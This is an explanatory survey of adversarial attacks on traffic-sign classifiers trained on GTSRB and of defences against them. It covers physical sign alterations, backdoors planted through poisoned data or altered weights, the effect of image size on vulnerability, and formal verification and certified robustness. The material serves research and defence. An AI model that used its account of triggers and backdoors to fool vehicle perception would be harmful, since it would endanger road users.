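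High accuracy does not protect a classifier against a sign altered to cause mistakes, because accuracy is an average over pictures that nobody selected for that purpose. The classifier that Eykholt and colleagues attacked correctly identified more than 95% of test pictures but only 2 of 15 pictures of the altered sign. Unlike random errors, physical attacks tend to work either nearly always or not at all on a given car. An attacker who can rent the same model of car can keep trying attacks until one works, and the altered sign may then work against every car that runs the same software. In that case, the average success rate over many attacks and cars is a poor measure of the risk.

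### Poisoned training data

An attacker who can tamper with the training data can plant a weakness instead of searching for one afterwards. *LoRA as Oracle* (2026) describes the usual method, in which the attacker adds a small pattern, the trigger, to a small fraction of the training pictures and often labels those pictures falsely. The trained network then behaves normally on ordinary pictures but gives the attacker's chosen answer when the trigger appears. This hidden response is called a backdoor. Test accuracy doesn't reveal it, because the test pictures don't contain the trigger.

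GTSRB has long been a common test case for backdoors, including those planted without changing the training data. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) describes an attack that alters the weights of a finished network. The paper reports 97.6% accuracy on GTSRB with the backdoor and 98.0% without it, and the trigger worked 70.8% and 75.0% of the time on two types of network. The lost accuracy would amount to about 50 pictures in the official test set, and two physical signs contribute more than that. A buyer without the original network for comparison would have no reason to be suspicious.

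Detection works well under favourable conditions. A detector in *Securing Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) told poisoned GTSRB pictures from clean ones more than 99% of the time, but it had trained on the same kind of poison, and half of the pictures were poisoned. Real attackers would alter far fewer pictures and would not supply examples to train on. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) uses more demanding tests, which include triggers that change a single pixel and only as much poisoned data as the attack needs to work about 90% of the time. Reliable triggers are also easier to detect. In *Low-ASR Backdoors* (2026), a detector gave a clear signal on GTSRB when the trigger nearly always worked, and a much weaker one when it often failed.

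## Why the number of pixels matters

An attacker who follows the gradient adds up thousands of tiny effects, one for each pixel value in the image. A larger image has more values, so it might be easier to attack. GTSRB classifiers take images from 32 by 32 to 299 by 299 pixels, and their test accuracy doesn't show whether this difference in size affects safety.

### Small changes that add up

The simplest case is a linear classifier that has to tell a speed limit of 30 from one of 80. It multiplies each number in the image by a weight, adds up the products, and answers "80" if the total, the score, is above zero. Suppose an attacker may change each number by at most e. The score rises most if the attacker adds e wherever the weight is positive and subtracts e wherever it is negative. Each number then contributes e times the size of its weight:

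largest change in score = e × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_d|)

The sum in brackets is the L1 norm of the weights, and d is the input dimension. To compare classifiers with different input dimensions, suppose that all the weights have the same absolute value and that their L2 norm, or length, is 1. The squares of the d weights then add up to 1, so each weight has an absolute value of 1/√d. The L1 norm is therefore d × 1/√d = √d.

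A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 numbers, so the attacker can move the score by up to 55e. An image of 299 by 299 pixels has 268,203 numbers, which raises the limit to 518e, or 9.3 times as much. Random noise that raises or lowers each number by e typically moves the score by only about e, whatever the size of the image, because most of the effects cancel. A classifier can therefore cope well with camera noise and still fail under an attack that changes each pixel no more than the noise does.

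This calculation leaves out the classifier's ordinary score, which may also grow with the image. Suppose a program replaces each pixel with a block of four identical ones. Giving each copy half the old weight keeps the length of the weight vector at 1, since four squares of w/2 add up to w². The attacker's effect on the score and the ordinary score both double, so the attacker needs the same e as before. Extra pixels help the attacker only if they increase the attacker's effect by a larger factor than they increase the ordinary score.

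### Networks before and after training

Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2019), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, proved that the square root also applies to many deep networks at initialisation, when the weights are still random. If an attacker can change each number by a fixed amount, the resulting rise in the loss grows in proportion to √d, almost regardless of how the layers connect. The proof uses a first-order approximation, which treats the loss as a straight line over the small range of the attack, and it makes several assumptions:

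- The random weights have an average of 0 and a variance of 2 divided by the number of inputs to the neuron, which is a standard starting rule.
- Weights in different layers are independent, and weights that lead into the same neuron are uncorrelated.
- The activation function sets half of the sums to zero, independently of the weights.
- Every input number reaches the output through the same pattern of connections. This is nearly true of convolutional networks, except at the edges of the picture.

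The theorems don't cover residual networks, a common design with shortcuts between layers.

Vulnerability grows with image size because of the rule that sets the network's starting weights. To keep signals equally strong from layer to layer, the rule makes the typical weight shrink like 1/√d, where d is the number of inputs. The gradient for each input then also shrinks like 1/√d, but it would have to shrink like 1/d to stop vulnerability from growing. Starting with smaller weights would make the signal die out in a deep network, and the network could not learn.

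The result also depends on how one measures the attack. The L2 norm of the gradient does not grow with d in these networks, so a larger image does not help an attacker if the L2 norm of the total change has a fixed limit. The square root appears because allowing every number to change by the same amount permits a larger total change in a larger image.

Training changes the weights, so the proof no longer applies. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues therefore trained networks on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of everyday photographs in ten classes, each 32 by 32 pixels. They enlarged the photographs to 64, 128 and 256 pixels a side by copying pixels, and used networks with the same number of weights for every size. The gradients still grew with √d, and the networks became easier to attack. The copied pixels added no information, and a network that averaged them would have been as robust as before,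 so the extra vulnerability came from the networks, not the photographs. Accuracy was the same at every size, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the problem.

Adversarial training reduced the effect. When it was strong enough, image size no longer made a difference, but by then accuracy had begun to fall. Networks that shrink their internal maps by averaging blocks of values were more robust than networks that skip positions or keep only the largest value in each block, and about as accurate. They were still less robust than the theory had predicted.

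They also found that further training, after the training loss had reached its minimum, sometimes improved test accuracy but made the networks much easier to attack. This matters to anyone trying to gain the last few tenths of a percentage point on GTSRB.

### Nearly everything is close to a boundary

Other researchers have looked for the cause in geometry. An image stored as d numbers is a point in a d-dimensional space, and a classifier divides that space into regions, one for each class. In many such spaces, nearly every point lies close to any region that fills half the space. Mathematicians call this concentration of measure.

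The effect can be illustrated with a sphere of radius 1. In three dimensions, extending the northern hemisphere southwards by 0.1 increases its share of the surface from 50% to 55%. In 3,072 dimensions, the same extension leaves less than one part in seven million of the surface uncovered. If one class occupies the southern half of that sphere and its pictures are spread evenly over it, a small change would cause almost any of them to be misclassified.

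Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved a similar result for images. They treat each image as a point in a cube, with every number between 0 and 1, and consider a class whose region fills at most half of the cube. U is the highest density that the pictures of this class reach anywhere in the cube, where a density of 1 means that they are spread evenly. For a random picture of the class, the probability that the classifier misreads it, or would misread it after an L2 change of at most ε, is at least

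1 − U × exp(−πε²) / (2πε)

The published theorem has 2π in the exponent. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) corrects this to π.

With U = 1 and ε = 1, the bound is 99.3%. Spread evenly, a total L2 change of 1 alters each color value by about 4.6 brightness levels out of 255 in a 32×32-pixel image, but by only about half a level in a 299×299-pixel image. The theorem applies to every classifier, even one that makes no mistakes on unaltered pictures. The bound is much weaker for the L∞ norm. With U = 1 and a largest change of 0.03, the formula gives −4.3, which is uninformative because a probability can't be negative.

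The argument depends on U. A typical point in the cube looks like coloured static, but neighbouring pixels in a photograph of a road sign are mostly alike. Photographs therefore fill a tiny part of the cube, and U can be so large that the bound is useless. *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples* (2019) raises the related objection that the argument fails if real images lie far from the boundary of their class. Shafahi and colleagues themselves concluded that the distribution of the data matters more than the number of dimensions.

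Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, derived a condition the data must meet for a robust classifier to exist. If a classifier labels all but a share δ of the pictures correctly under every L2 change up to ε, then at least one class must have all but a share δ of its pictures in a region whose volume is at most C × exp(−dε), where d is the input dimension and C depends on the classifier. This upper limit shrinks exponentially as d grows.

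A robust classifier requires tiny regions, but they aren't enough, because two classes could occupy the same one. Pal and colleagues proved that a robust classifier exists if the classes' regions are also more than 2ε apart, except for a small overlap. This classifier extends each region by ε in every direction and gives the same answer throughout the extended region. Their general proof doesn't provide a way to find the classifier.

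Finding a robust program from examples may be the harder part. In *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, Prach and Lampert (2024) constructed an artificial problem in which each input has many large numbers, all +1 or −1, and one very small number. The sign of the small number gives the class, and the large numbers also determine it, but through an arbitrary rule. A program can quickly learn to read the small number, but an attacker can erase that number with a tiny change. A robust program has to learn the rule instead. With 20 large numbers there are already about a million combinations, and the class of one can't be inferred from the classes of the others.

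They found signs of the same problem in CIFAR-10. They calculated the principal components of the images, which are the directions in which the images vary most, and removed the strongest 512 of the 3,072. This left only about 2% of the variance, yet an ordinary network trained on it classified about 85% of the test images correctly. Faint patterns can therefore be very informative, and an attacker can overwrite them with a small change. This fits the explanation in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) that attacks succeed because of patterns in the data that predict the class well but that a small change can destroy. Larger images probably contain more of this fine detail, so the effects of the data and the number of pixels are hard to separate.

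### The same pictures at four sizes

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues ran the largest direct test of image size described here. They reduced high-resolution pictures to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels a side, so that the content stayed the same while the input dimension grew from 12,288 to 480,000. They used three datasets, none of which contains traffic signs: 4,500 photographs of vegetable seeds in 15 classes, 15,000 photographs of food in 30 classes, and 17,411 computer-generated pictures to be classified by which of ten programs made them.

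For each dataset and size, they trained four types of network. Three were convolutional networks (MobileNet, EfficientNet and ResNet50), and the fourth was a small classifier attached to CLIP, which was pre-trained on images with captions. They trained each type without a defence, with adversarial training, with JPEG compression of every input, and with a program that removes noise from every input. This made 192 networks in total.

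The researchers first checked whether the pictures of each class fill enough of the cube for the geometric bound to apply. They drew the smallest box around the pictures of a class, with its sides along the principal components, and calculated its volume. This requires more pictures than there are numbers in each picture, so they used smaller images, 32 to 96 pixels wide, and made at least 30,000 altered copies per class. For an average class of seeds at 32 pixels, the volume was exp(−0.80 × 3,072), a decimal point followed by more than a thousand zeros. At 96 pixels, the factor was 2.91 instead of 0.80, so the volume shrank faster than exponentially as the count of numbers in each picture grew.

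With boxes that small, the bound is uninformative for realistic attacks. It rises above zero only when the mean squared change, the average of the squared changes to all the numbers, is about 0.25 or more, which is enough to turn any picture into a uniform grey. The attacks in the study mostly needed between a ten-thousandth and a millionth, or even less. The boxes may be too small, because the altered copies come from only a few hundred original pictures per class in some datasets, but the gap between 0.25 and the changes the attacks needed is very large. The result does not show that a robust classifier exists, because the researchers had no practical way to check whether the classes are far enough apart.

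They then attacked every network with many small gradient steps, stopping as soon as the answer changed, and recorded the mean squared change that was enough to change the answer for 90% of the correctly classified pictures. The table lists this value in millionths, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. The last column lists the total L2 change, which is the square root of the product of the mean squared change and the input dimension.

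| Dataset and network | Mean squared change at 64 pixels | At 400 pixels | Reduction | Total L2 change, 64 to 400 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds, CLIP without defence | 1.74 | 0.173 | 10-fold | 0.15 to 0.29 |
| Seeds, most robust at each size | 667 | 43.2 | 15-fold | 2.9 to 4.6 |
| Food, most robust at each size | 316 | 56.8 | 6-fold | 2.0 to 5.2 |
| Generated, most robust at each size | 71.1 | 3.08 | 23-fold | 0.93 to 1.2 |
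| Generated, ResNet50 without defence | 6.93 | 0.053 | 132-fold | 0.29 to 0.16 |

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues conclude that attacks become easier as resolution grows, which is right when judged by the change per pixel. But the mean squared change is the total squared change divided by the number of pixels, and an image of 400 by 400 pixels has 39 times as many as one of 64 by 64. If the same total L2 change were enough at both sizes, the mean squared change would fall 39-fold. For CLIP on the seeds it fell only tenfold, so the attacker needed about twice the total L2 change. All 16 food networks also needed a larger total change at 400 pixels than at 64.

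For the generated pictures, however, the mean squared change fell more than 39-fold in seven of the 16 networks, so the larger images were easier to attack by either measure. The programs that made these pictures probably differ in the faint, fine traces they leave, which small images lose and an attacker can easily disturb in large ones.

The mean squared change is the better guide to whether an attack is visible, because a person looking at a picture notices how much its pixels change. The total L2 change is better for testing the theory of Simon-Gabriel's group. For networks at initialisation, the theory predicts that the total L2 change stays constant as images get larger, so the mean squared change falls 39-fold. For most of the trained networks in the table, the fall was smaller.

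CLIP resizes every picture to 224 by 224 pixels before the network processes it, so the network's own input dimension never changed and can't explain the tenfold fall. A likelier reason is that larger pictures let an attacker make finer patterns. An image of 64 by 64 pixels has only 8% as many numbers as the network takes in, and enlarging it can produce only coarse patterns, while an image of 400 by 400 pixels can also carry fine ones.

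Some of these attacks may also be impractical. The tenfold fall for CLIP corresponds to a drop in the typical change from about a third of a brightness level to about a tenth. Ordinary image files store only whole levels, so an attacker would have to round the changes, and the paper doesn't report whether the attacks still work after rounding.

The study also measured how much harder it is to force a particular wrong answer than to force any wrong answer. This matters for signs because an attacker may specifically want a 30 to be read as an 80. For the most robust seed classifiers, a targeted attack needed 3.8 times the mean squared change of an untargeted one at 64 pixels, but only 2.25 times at 400. The ratio also fell for food, from 3.6 to 2.6, while for the generated pictures it fell and then rose. Even for the hardest target class, the ratio never exceeded 6.5, so targeted attacks were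 harder but not prohibitively so.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether geometry, the structure of real pictures or the design of the networks is the main cause.

### Two input sizes on GTSRB

The closest evidence for traffic signs comes from the German case study, in which Berghoff and colleagues tested a smaller network that takes in 32 by 32 pixels and a larger one that takes in 299 by 299. In one test, a program could change every pixel by up to a small fixed amount (a limit in the L∞ norm). About half of the pictures that the smaller network had classified correctly stayed correct under every change the testers tried, compared with virtually none of the larger network's. Yet the larger network was more accurate, at 99.0% against 97.4%, and had coped better with most ordinary changes.

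The direction of the result fits the linear calculation, in which the larger input gives the attacker 9.3 times as much influence. But the two networks also differ in size and pre-training, either of which could affect robustness, and two networks are too few to separate the causes. Berghoff and colleagues attribute the differences in their scores only partly to structure and resolution. Training one design on GTSRB at several input sizes and attacking each version with the same budget would better isolate the effect of resolution, but none of the studies described here did that.

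The larger network's extra input also contains no extra information about the signs. No GTSRB picture is more than 266 pixels high or 232 wide, so software has to enlarge each one to 299 by 299 pixels, much as Simon-Gabriel's group enlarged the CIFAR-10 photographs. If the testers added the changes after this enlargement, the attack could use details finer than the camera recorded. Someone who tampers with a real sign can't do that, because the camera blurs such details. The near-zero score is therefore a better guide to what an attacker with access to the image inside the car's computer could do than to what paint or stickers could do.

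### Attackers who control only some of the pixels

Someone who alters a sign usually controls the sign's surface but not the sky or trees around it. In *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023) studied how much such limits reduce an attack's success. For each of 10,000 ImageNet pictures, they chose some of the 150,528 input numbers at random and let the attack change only those. Their ResNet50 network remained vulnerable until the attack could change fewer than about 10% of the numbers.

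With an L∞ budget, an attack's success depended on the budget times the share of the numbers the attacker could change, so an attacker who could change a quarter of them needed four times the budget of one who could change them all. With an L2 budget, success depended on the budget times the square root of the share, so the same attacker needed only twice the budget. Godfrey and colleagues found the same pattern in smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10.

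Both rules follow from the linear classifier. If all its weights are the same size, a quarter of them have a quarter of the total L1 norm but half of the total L2 norm, because the L2 norm is the square root of the sum of squares. So a large network trained on photographs followed the same scaling as a single weighted sum. This is good evidence that many attacks work because small effects add up, and not only because of the geometry of high-dimensional space.

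Restricting an attacker to the surface of a traffic sign gives little protection. With a margin of 10% on each side, a round sign covers about 55% of its GTSRB crop, so by the L∞ rule the attacker would need a little less than twice the budget. This estimate is rough because the experiment used randomly chosen numbers, whereas a sign's surface is a single connected area in the part of the picture that matters most. A small sticker or a thin ring along the edge covers much less of the crop, which helps to explain why such attacks make large, visible changes within a small area.

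### What smaller pictures lose

Sun, Zhu and Lin (2019), in *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically*, found that shrinking the input makes a network more robust to attack only up to a point. They resized handwritten digits, photographs of house numbers and the CIFAR-10 pictures to a range of sizes, trained similar networks at each size and attacked them in several ways. Under most of the attacks, robustness first rose with image size and then fell. Accuracy on unaltered pictures was also lower at the smallest sizes. Sun and colleagues attributed this to overfitting, meaning that the networks learned peculiarities of the training pictures that did not carry over to new ones.

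In the 2011 contest, small pictures made GTSRB signs harder to recognize even without an attacker. Stallkamp and colleagues broke down the accuracy of each program, and of the people, by the size of the sign. All of them did worst on signs up to 25 pixels across, where the random forest and the linear baseline lost the most accuracy. People kept improving as the signs got larger. The average group made no mistakes on signs above 75 pixels, and the best person made none above 45.

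The programs' accuracy dipped on the largest signs. Stallkamp and colleagues suggest that motion blur and double images may be the cause, since both are common when the sign is close to the car. They also point out that there are few large pictures, so a single difficult sign can lower the result. An excess of pixels is an unlikely cause, because the programs rescaled every picture to a fixed size or worked from a summary of a rescaled one.

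Low resolution can make speed limits hard to tell apart. In a crop of 32 by 32 pixels with the usual margin, the sign is about 27 pixels across, and each digit is perhaps seven pixels wide. The 3 in "30" differs from the 8 in "80" mainly in two short strokes on the left, each covering only a few pixels. If the sign was only 15 pixels across when the camera filmed it, enlarging the crop doesn't restore those strokes. Shrinking a sign from 222 pixels across to 32 discards about 98% of its pixels, including detail that the camera captured as the car got closer.

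The contest networks still did well with small inputs. Sermanet's network took in 32 by 32 pixels, and the winning committee cropped out the margin and scaled the sign to 48 by 48. These sizes are enough for ordinary accuracy on most GTSRB signs, but they leave the least room for error on the signs where a mistake is most dangerous.

Shrinking the picture has also done badly as a defence compared with adversarial training. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues assembled about 80,000 ImageNet photographs of 256 by 256 pixels in 12 broad classes, and trained networks against attacks on the originals and on reduced versions. At the same level of vulnerability, the networks trained on the originals were much more accurate. Adversarial training apparently taught them to ignore the patterns attackers use while keeping the useful detail, whereas shrinking removes both.

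Prach and Lampert tried a cruder reduction, keeping only the 16 strongest principal components of the CIFAR-10 photographs. These components still contained 72% of the variance, but an ordinary convolutional network classified only 43% of the test pictures correctly. An attacker can hardly erase these patterns, but they were not the ones that distinguished the classes.

Shrinking the food photographs from 400 to 64 pixels increased the mean squared change needed to fool an undefended ResNet50 about 8-fold, while adversarial training at 400 pixels increased it 33-fold. JPEG compression, which also discards fine detail, made the CLIP-based food classifier easier to fool at every size.

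On the generated pictures, the order was reversed, and an undefended ResNet50 at 64 pixels withstood far larger changes per pixel than an adversarially trained one at 400. Road signs are probably more like the food photographs, since their shapes and digits are bold and high in contrast, but none of these studies made the comparison on signs. A developer who shrinks the input to gain robustness would have to check separately that the classifier can still tell a distant 30 from an 80.

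## What can be proved about a sign classifier

A search for harmful changes can show that a classifier fails, but only a proof could show that it never will, because a better search might find changes that the first one missed.

### Local robustness

The property that researchers usually try to prove is local robustness. For an image x and a budget e, a classifier f is locally robust if

f(x′) = f(x) for every image x′ within distance e of x

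The distance is usually the L∞ norm, so every number in the image may rise or fall by up to e. The definition doesn't require the answer to be correct, so a classifier that answered "stop" to every image would satisfy it. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test images that a classifier gets right and for which they have also proved that the definition holds. The tutorial *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) describes this as a lower bound on accuracy under attack. Testing the classifier with actual attacks gives an upper bound.

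Postovan and Erașcu (2023), in *Benchmarking Local Robustness of High-Accuracy Binary Neural Networks*, state the problem as a set of conditions for a program to check. They use one variable for each number in a GTSRB image and one for each class score. If a colour value is 24 and the budget is 10, its variable must lie between 14 and 34. They then add the condition that would disprove robustness, that some other class scores at least as high as the right one. If the program finds values that meet all these conditions, it has found an adversarial image. The classifier is locally robust at that image if the program proves that no such values exist.

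### Passing bounds through the layers

The cheapest kind of proof calculates how far each neuron's output can move. Suppose an image has only two numbers, x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.4, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the network has two neurons:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

margin = h₁ − 2h₂ − 0.1

The margin is the score of the correct class minus the score of the only other class, so the classifier is right when the margin is above zero. For the unaltered image, h₁ is 1.0, h₂ is 0.2 and the margin is 0.5.

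With a budget of 0.05, x₁ lies between 0.55 and 0.65 and x₂ between 0.35 and 0.45. So h₁ is at least 0.9, h₂ is at most 0.3, and the margin is at least 0.9 − 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.2. This short calculation, called interval bound propagation, covers every image within the budget.

With a budget of 0.1, the same steps give a margin of at least 0.8 − 0.8 − 0.1 = −0.1, which doesn't rule out a misclassification, although no image within that budget causes one. The bound is too low because it combines the lowest h₁, which needs x₁ = 0.5, with the highest h₂, which needs x₁ = 0.7, and no image has both. Linear bound propagation avoids this by keeping formulas in x₁ and x₂ instead of ranges. Since x₁ − x₂ can't fall below zero here, the margin equals 3x₂ − x₁ − 0.1, and its lowest value is 0.9 − 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.1.

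An attacker with a budget of 0.2 can choose x₁ = 0.8 and x₂ = 0.2, which gives a margin of −0.3 and refutes the property. The interval result for a budget of 0.1 left the property undecided.

These methods take a moderate amount of computation. *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wicker, Patane and colleagues, 2023) gives the running time of interval propagation as proportional to the number of layers and the size of the largest weight matrix, and that of linear propagation as proportional to the square of the number of layers. Large images cause more trouble by loosening the bounds than by adding computation. A budget of e widens the range of a weighted sum by e times the L1 norm of its weights in each direction, and the same quantity makes large inputs easier to attack. The largest budget the method can certify therefore tends to shrink as images grow.

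### Splitting into cases

If x₁ − x₂ could be either positive or negative, no single linear formula would describe h₂ exactly, so an exact method would treat the two cases separately. Each case contains only linear conditions, which a solver can handle easily, but n neurons can produce up to 2ⁿ combinations of cases. Even the small GTSRB network in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* computes about 16,000 sums in its first layer alone and applies to each the rule that sets negative values to zero.

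Solvers can skip most combinations because the bounds rule them out, and the best current tools alternate between splitting and bounding. The problem is still NP-complete, and no known method is fast on every network. According to *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026), the computation exact methods need grows exponentially with the size of the network in the worst case. Developers therefore have to choose between approximate bounds, which can leave a true property unproved, and a complete search, which takes more computation (*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, 2026).

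Two early projects used traffic signs among their test cases. *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2017) divides the permitted changes to an image into small steps and uses a constraint solver to search them layer by layer. Its guarantee covers the chosen family of steps. *A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (Wu, Wicker and colleagues, 2020) turns the search into a game in which one player picks a feature of the image and the other changes pixels within it. Solving the game gives upper and lower bounds on the distance to the nearest adversarial image. The method assumes a known limit on how fast the network's output can change, so a finite grid of images can stand for all the images in between.

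Some later networks are built so that the margin can change by at most L for each unit of L2 distance. A margin of m then guarantees that the answer stays the same within a distance of m/L, and no separate verification program is needed.

### Adding noise

Randomised smoothing works with networks of any size because it looks only at their answers. Chandrasekaran, Tang and colleagues (2019), in *Rearchitecting Classification Frameworks For Increased Robustness*, summarise the method, which they take from Cohen and colleagues. The program adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of the picture, and its answer is the class that the network gives most often. Let p_A be a lower bound on the probability of that class and p_B an upper bound on the probability of the runner-up. The answer can't change within an L2 distance of

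R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. If σ is 0.25 and the two probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, then R = 0.125 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.32. The proof works because a small change to the picture shifts the cloud of noisy copies only slightly. The old and new clouds overlap so much that the network can't give very different answers to them on average.

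The guarantee applies to the noisy majority vote, not to the original network, so a car would have to run the network many times on each picture. It's also statistical. If a tester wants 99.9% confidence and all of 100,000 noisy copies get the same class, the lower bound on p_A is 0.99993, which limits R to about 3.8σ.

For L∞ changes, the guarantee weakens as the image grows. Changing each of d numbers by e gives an L2 distance of e√d, so a radius of R only covers changes of up to R/√d in every number. A radius of 0.32 covers about 1.5 brightness levels out of 255 in a 32 by 32 pixel image, but only 0.16 of a level in a 299 by 299 pixel image. Certifying two levels in the larger image would take a σ of at least 1.07, which is more than the difference between black and white, while 0.11 would be enough in the smaller one.

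A network can average out some of the noise over neighbouring pixels. If the large picture is only an enlargement of the small one, this cancels the disadvantage of the extra pixels but doesn't make them an advantage. Other kinds of noise don't solve the problem either. *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) proves that any noise that guarantees a fixed L∞ budget for every possible network must grow in proportion to √d on nearly every pixel.

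Chandrasekaran and colleagues tried to get larger certified radii on road signs by first establishing the sign's shape with a laser scanner, which paint and stickers don't affect. The classifier then has to choose only among signs of that shape, and they found that fewer classes increase the certified radius. The scheme could stop an attacker from turning a stop sign into a speed limit, but not from turning a 30 into an 80, because those signs have the same shape.

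### Traffic signs in the verification competition

Since 2020, developers have compared their verification tools in an annual competition, VNN-COMP. Postovan and Erașcu contributed a set of GTSRB problems in 2023. Their three networks are binarised, so most weights and activations can only be −1 or 1. This shrinks the most accurate network from 6,932 to 226 kibibytes, small enough for cheap hardware in a car. The networks take images of 64, 48 and 30 pixels a side, with test accuracies of 96.45%, 95.28% and 81.54% respectively.

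For each network, they chose three test pictures at random and set budgets of 1, 3, 5, 10 and 15 brightness levels, for a total of 45 problems. Each tool had eight minutes per problem. The organisers gave 10 points for a correct result and deducted 150 for a wrong one or a missing counterexample. The newer figures in the table come from *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026).

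| Tool | Proved, both years | Refuted in 2023 | Penalties in 2023 | Refuted in 2026 | Penalties in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 39 | 3 | 36 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 0 | 31 | 4 | none listed | none listed |
| Marabou | 0 | 18 | 1 | did not enter | did not enter |
| PyRAT | 0 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Vibecheck | 0 | did not enter | did not enter | 22 | 0 |

No tool proved any case in either year. In 2026, α,β-CROWN refuted 36 of the 45, and nine remained undecided. The competition's list of running times suggests which ones. The problems appear in groups of five, and those later in a group generally take less time, as would be expected if each group tests one picture at five increasing budgets. If so, eight of the undecided cases have a budget of one level and the ninth has a budget of three. At five levels or more, α,β-CROWN found an adversarial image for every picture, each in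 less than four seconds.

The zero in the table is due more to the networks than to the tools, because these classifiers do fail when pixels change by five levels out of 255. Binarisation may be part of the reason, because a neuron that can only output −1 or 1 switches from one to the other when its sum crosses zero. This jump also makes proofs harder, since a tool has to allow for both outputs whenever the sum's range includes zero.

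The same tools did much better on other problems. In the main part of the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN proved 1,982 properties. It settled all 186 problems about a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, whose networks have only five inputs. It also proved all 18 problems about VGG16, which has 138 million weights and 150,528 inputs, though some of those problems allow only one pixel to change. A network's size is therefore a poor guide to whether a proof will succeed.

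A claimed proof can also be wrong. Eight of the 13 tools had at least one incorrect result or missing counterexample in 2026. α,β-CROWN had one, in a set of problems with deliberately hidden counterexamples, while an early version of a new tool had 955. Wrong proofs are hard to catch because the organisers accept a proof unless another tool finds a valid counterexample. On one set of 200 image problems, a tool called ACT reported a proof for every problem, in about a second each, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. The people who proposed the set had already removed the problems for which they could find counterexamples, so the scores can't show whether ACT made an advance or has a bug. Ladner and colleagues say a longer-term goal is for tools to produce proofs that a second program can check.

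Rounding is another source of error. Most proofs treat a network's arithmetic as exact, but computers round every result, so different machines can classify an image differently if it is very close to the boundary between two classes.

### A Bayesian network for two signs

Wicker and colleagues obtained proofs on GTSRB, but for a much easier task. They kept two of the 43 classes, the 50 km/h limit and the roadworks sign, and used 5,000 training and 1,000 test pictures. Each picture was 28 by 28 pixels, or 2,352 numbers. Their network is Bayesian, so each weight is a probability distribution instead of a fixed value, and the confidence in a class is an average over the possible weights. To bound that average, they sampled sets of weights, drew a box around each set, and passed the ranges of the weights and pixels through the network together.

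After ordinary training, Wicker and colleagues' network was 98% accurate, but they couldn't certify any of the pictures they tested. They then trained it with a method that accounts for the worst case within a set limit. With a limit of 2/255, they could certify that 53.8% of 250 test pictures were correctly classified. Accuracy fell to 72% (the paper also gives 74%), on a task where guessing would get about half right if the classes were balanced. They say this accuracy is too low for use.

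They also tried to certify that the network stays unsure about pictures that belong to neither class. Each proof had to show that no change within the budget raises the confidence in either class above 55%. This succeeded for 398 of 400 images of random noise, nine of ten foreign signs and eight of ten nonsense signs, and each proof took 34 seconds on average. Ten pictures is a very small sample, and eight successes in ten are compatible with a true rate from 49 to 94%. A network that is often unsure about genuine signs is also more likely to be unsure about false ones. Still, a successful proof guarantees that nobody can make the network confident about an unfamiliar sign by changing its pixels slightly, which ordinary tests can't do.

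### The price in accuracy

Training for certification usually adds the calculated bounds to the loss, so the network learns weights for which the bounds are tight. Ladner and colleagues list results for six networks trained this way on everyday photographs with CTRAIN, a library from 2025. The table shows four of them. A proof attempt counts as a timeout after 1,000 seconds.

| Data and budget | Network | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
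|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |

Ordinary networks classify well over 95% of CIFAR-10 correctly, so even a budget of two levels lowers accuracy by more than ten percentage points, and one of eight levels lowers it by nearly 40. The wide network has the lower certified accuracy of the two at 2/255, but it also has many more timeouts. If every timeout had ended in a proof, its certified accuracy would have been higher than the other network's, at 74.6% against 72.6%. The comparison may therefore reflect the limits of the verifier rather than those of the network. Across all six networks, 2,994 attempts timed out, which adds up to nearly 35 days of computing.

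The loss of accuracy is probably smaller for road signs, which are easier to tell apart than everyday photographs. The smaller network in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* still classified 97.9% of unaltered GTSRB pictures correctly. But its certificates are for patches that cover part of the sign, not faint changes to every pixel, so the two losses aren't directly comparable.

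### Which changes a proof covers

A certificate applies to one picture and the changes within its budget. Certified accuracy on the GTSRB test set is therefore an estimate from 421 physical signs, and it doesn't apply to signs or weather missing from the test set. A car could run a fast bound calculation on each new picture, but this would show only that changes within the budget don't alter the answer, which could still be wrong.

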